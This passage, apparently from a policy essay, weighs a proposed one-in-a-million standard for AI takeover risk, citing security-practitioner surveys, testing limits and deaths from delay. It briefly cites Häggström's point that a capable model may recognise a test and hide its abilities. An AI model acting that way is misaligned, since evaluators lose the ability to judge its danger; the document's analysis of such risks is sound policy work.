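Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, came closer to asking about a threshold. They sought a Compton constant for AI, but used the term for how policymakers weigh the risk of losing control against the benefits of advanced AI. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the 111 respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals, and that 93 per cent had worked on AI policy.

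The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept for the sake of continued American leadership in AI. The survey defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths, which is far milder than extinction. Only 40 per cent thought the chance of one by 2050 was 5 per cent or greater. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21 per cent must have thought the risk was below 5 per cent but already at or above their limit. They would therefore want better than a 95 per cent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe.

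This result is relevant to premise 3 because the survey question already included the benefit of staying ahead of other countries. The survey, which the Future of Life Institute supported, closed on 15 July 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. National security officials may not share the public's views.

### If nobody can demonstrate one in a million

The main practical objection to the LessWrong proposal is that no developer could meet its standard. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million independent tests without a failure. The proposal's standard covers the system's whole effect on the world, over what might be billions of uses. Nobody could observe the failure that matters and then try again.

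Häggström adds that a capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do, and that evaluators have to run the model before they know whether it is safe, which may be dangerous. Buhl and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. They also note that some critics think safety cases in other industries have given false assurance.

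Expert judgement can't show that a system meets the one-in-a-million standard. Anthropic's Ben Mann, in the interview that prompted the proposal, said that people who haven't studied forecasting are bad at estimating any probability below 10 per cent, and that even trained forecasters find it hard without similar past events. A panel of optimists might sincerely conclude that a system was 99 per cent safe, but nobody has a good basis for telling whether it was 99.99 or 99.9999 per cent safe.

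For now, the proposal would therefore ban any system that might be able to take over. Its author could accept that, since the burden of proof is supposed to be on the developer. But then the precise number would not affect which systems get built, and a direct ban would be clearer. Saunders would also prefer a safety case that kept the risk within an acceptable limit whatever the benefits. He doubts that anyone will understand AI well enough to make such a case, so he expects to have to weigh risks against benefits instead.

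A strict rule can also increase total risk if only careful companies obey it. Anthropic used this argument to justify dropping its promise to pause, and Alexander uses it against SURA. Whether the risk rises depends on how much safer the careful companies are than their rivals, and on whether their stopping makes a global rule more likely.

The proposal calls for global regulation, which would meet this objection if every country enforced it. But under the proposal, any single developer that lacks the required confidence must also halt, and the objection applies fully to a halt by one developer. *An International Agreement* estimates that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

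### People who would die waiting

Delay also harms people who have not agreed to it. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk equal the number of people who ordinarily die in a little over an hour. Tightening the limit from one in 10,000 to one in a million would save about 790,000 expected lives among people now alive. If superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, more people than that would die during a five-day delay.

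No technology would end all deaths in a day. If AI prevented only a tenth of them, the acceptable delay would be about seven weeks. Counting future people changes the answer much more. With Häggström's figure of 10¹⁶ future people, the tighter limit would save about a trillion expected lives. A company that appeals to the deaths caused by delay therefore has to defend giving little or no weight to future generations.

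Defenders of a ban can also distinguish between imposing a new danger on people and failing to rescue them from an old one. A cancer patient can reasonably want AI to find a cure without being entitled to risk everyone else's life for it. This argument is weaker if the ban blocks safer research that would have found the cure. Partly for this reason, *An International Agreement* tries to keep its restrictions narrow. The paper accepts that the agreement would still forgo some benefits of AI and could make authoritarian abuses easier.

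Hansson's problem also applies to the ban. If one person who objects to the risk can veto building AI, a patient who objects to waiting could claim a veto over the ban. Individual consent can't settle whether to build AI when both choices affect everyone, but a democratic decision could. Voters who chose a ban could later lift it if the evidence improved, though this wouldn't help anyone who had died in the meantime.
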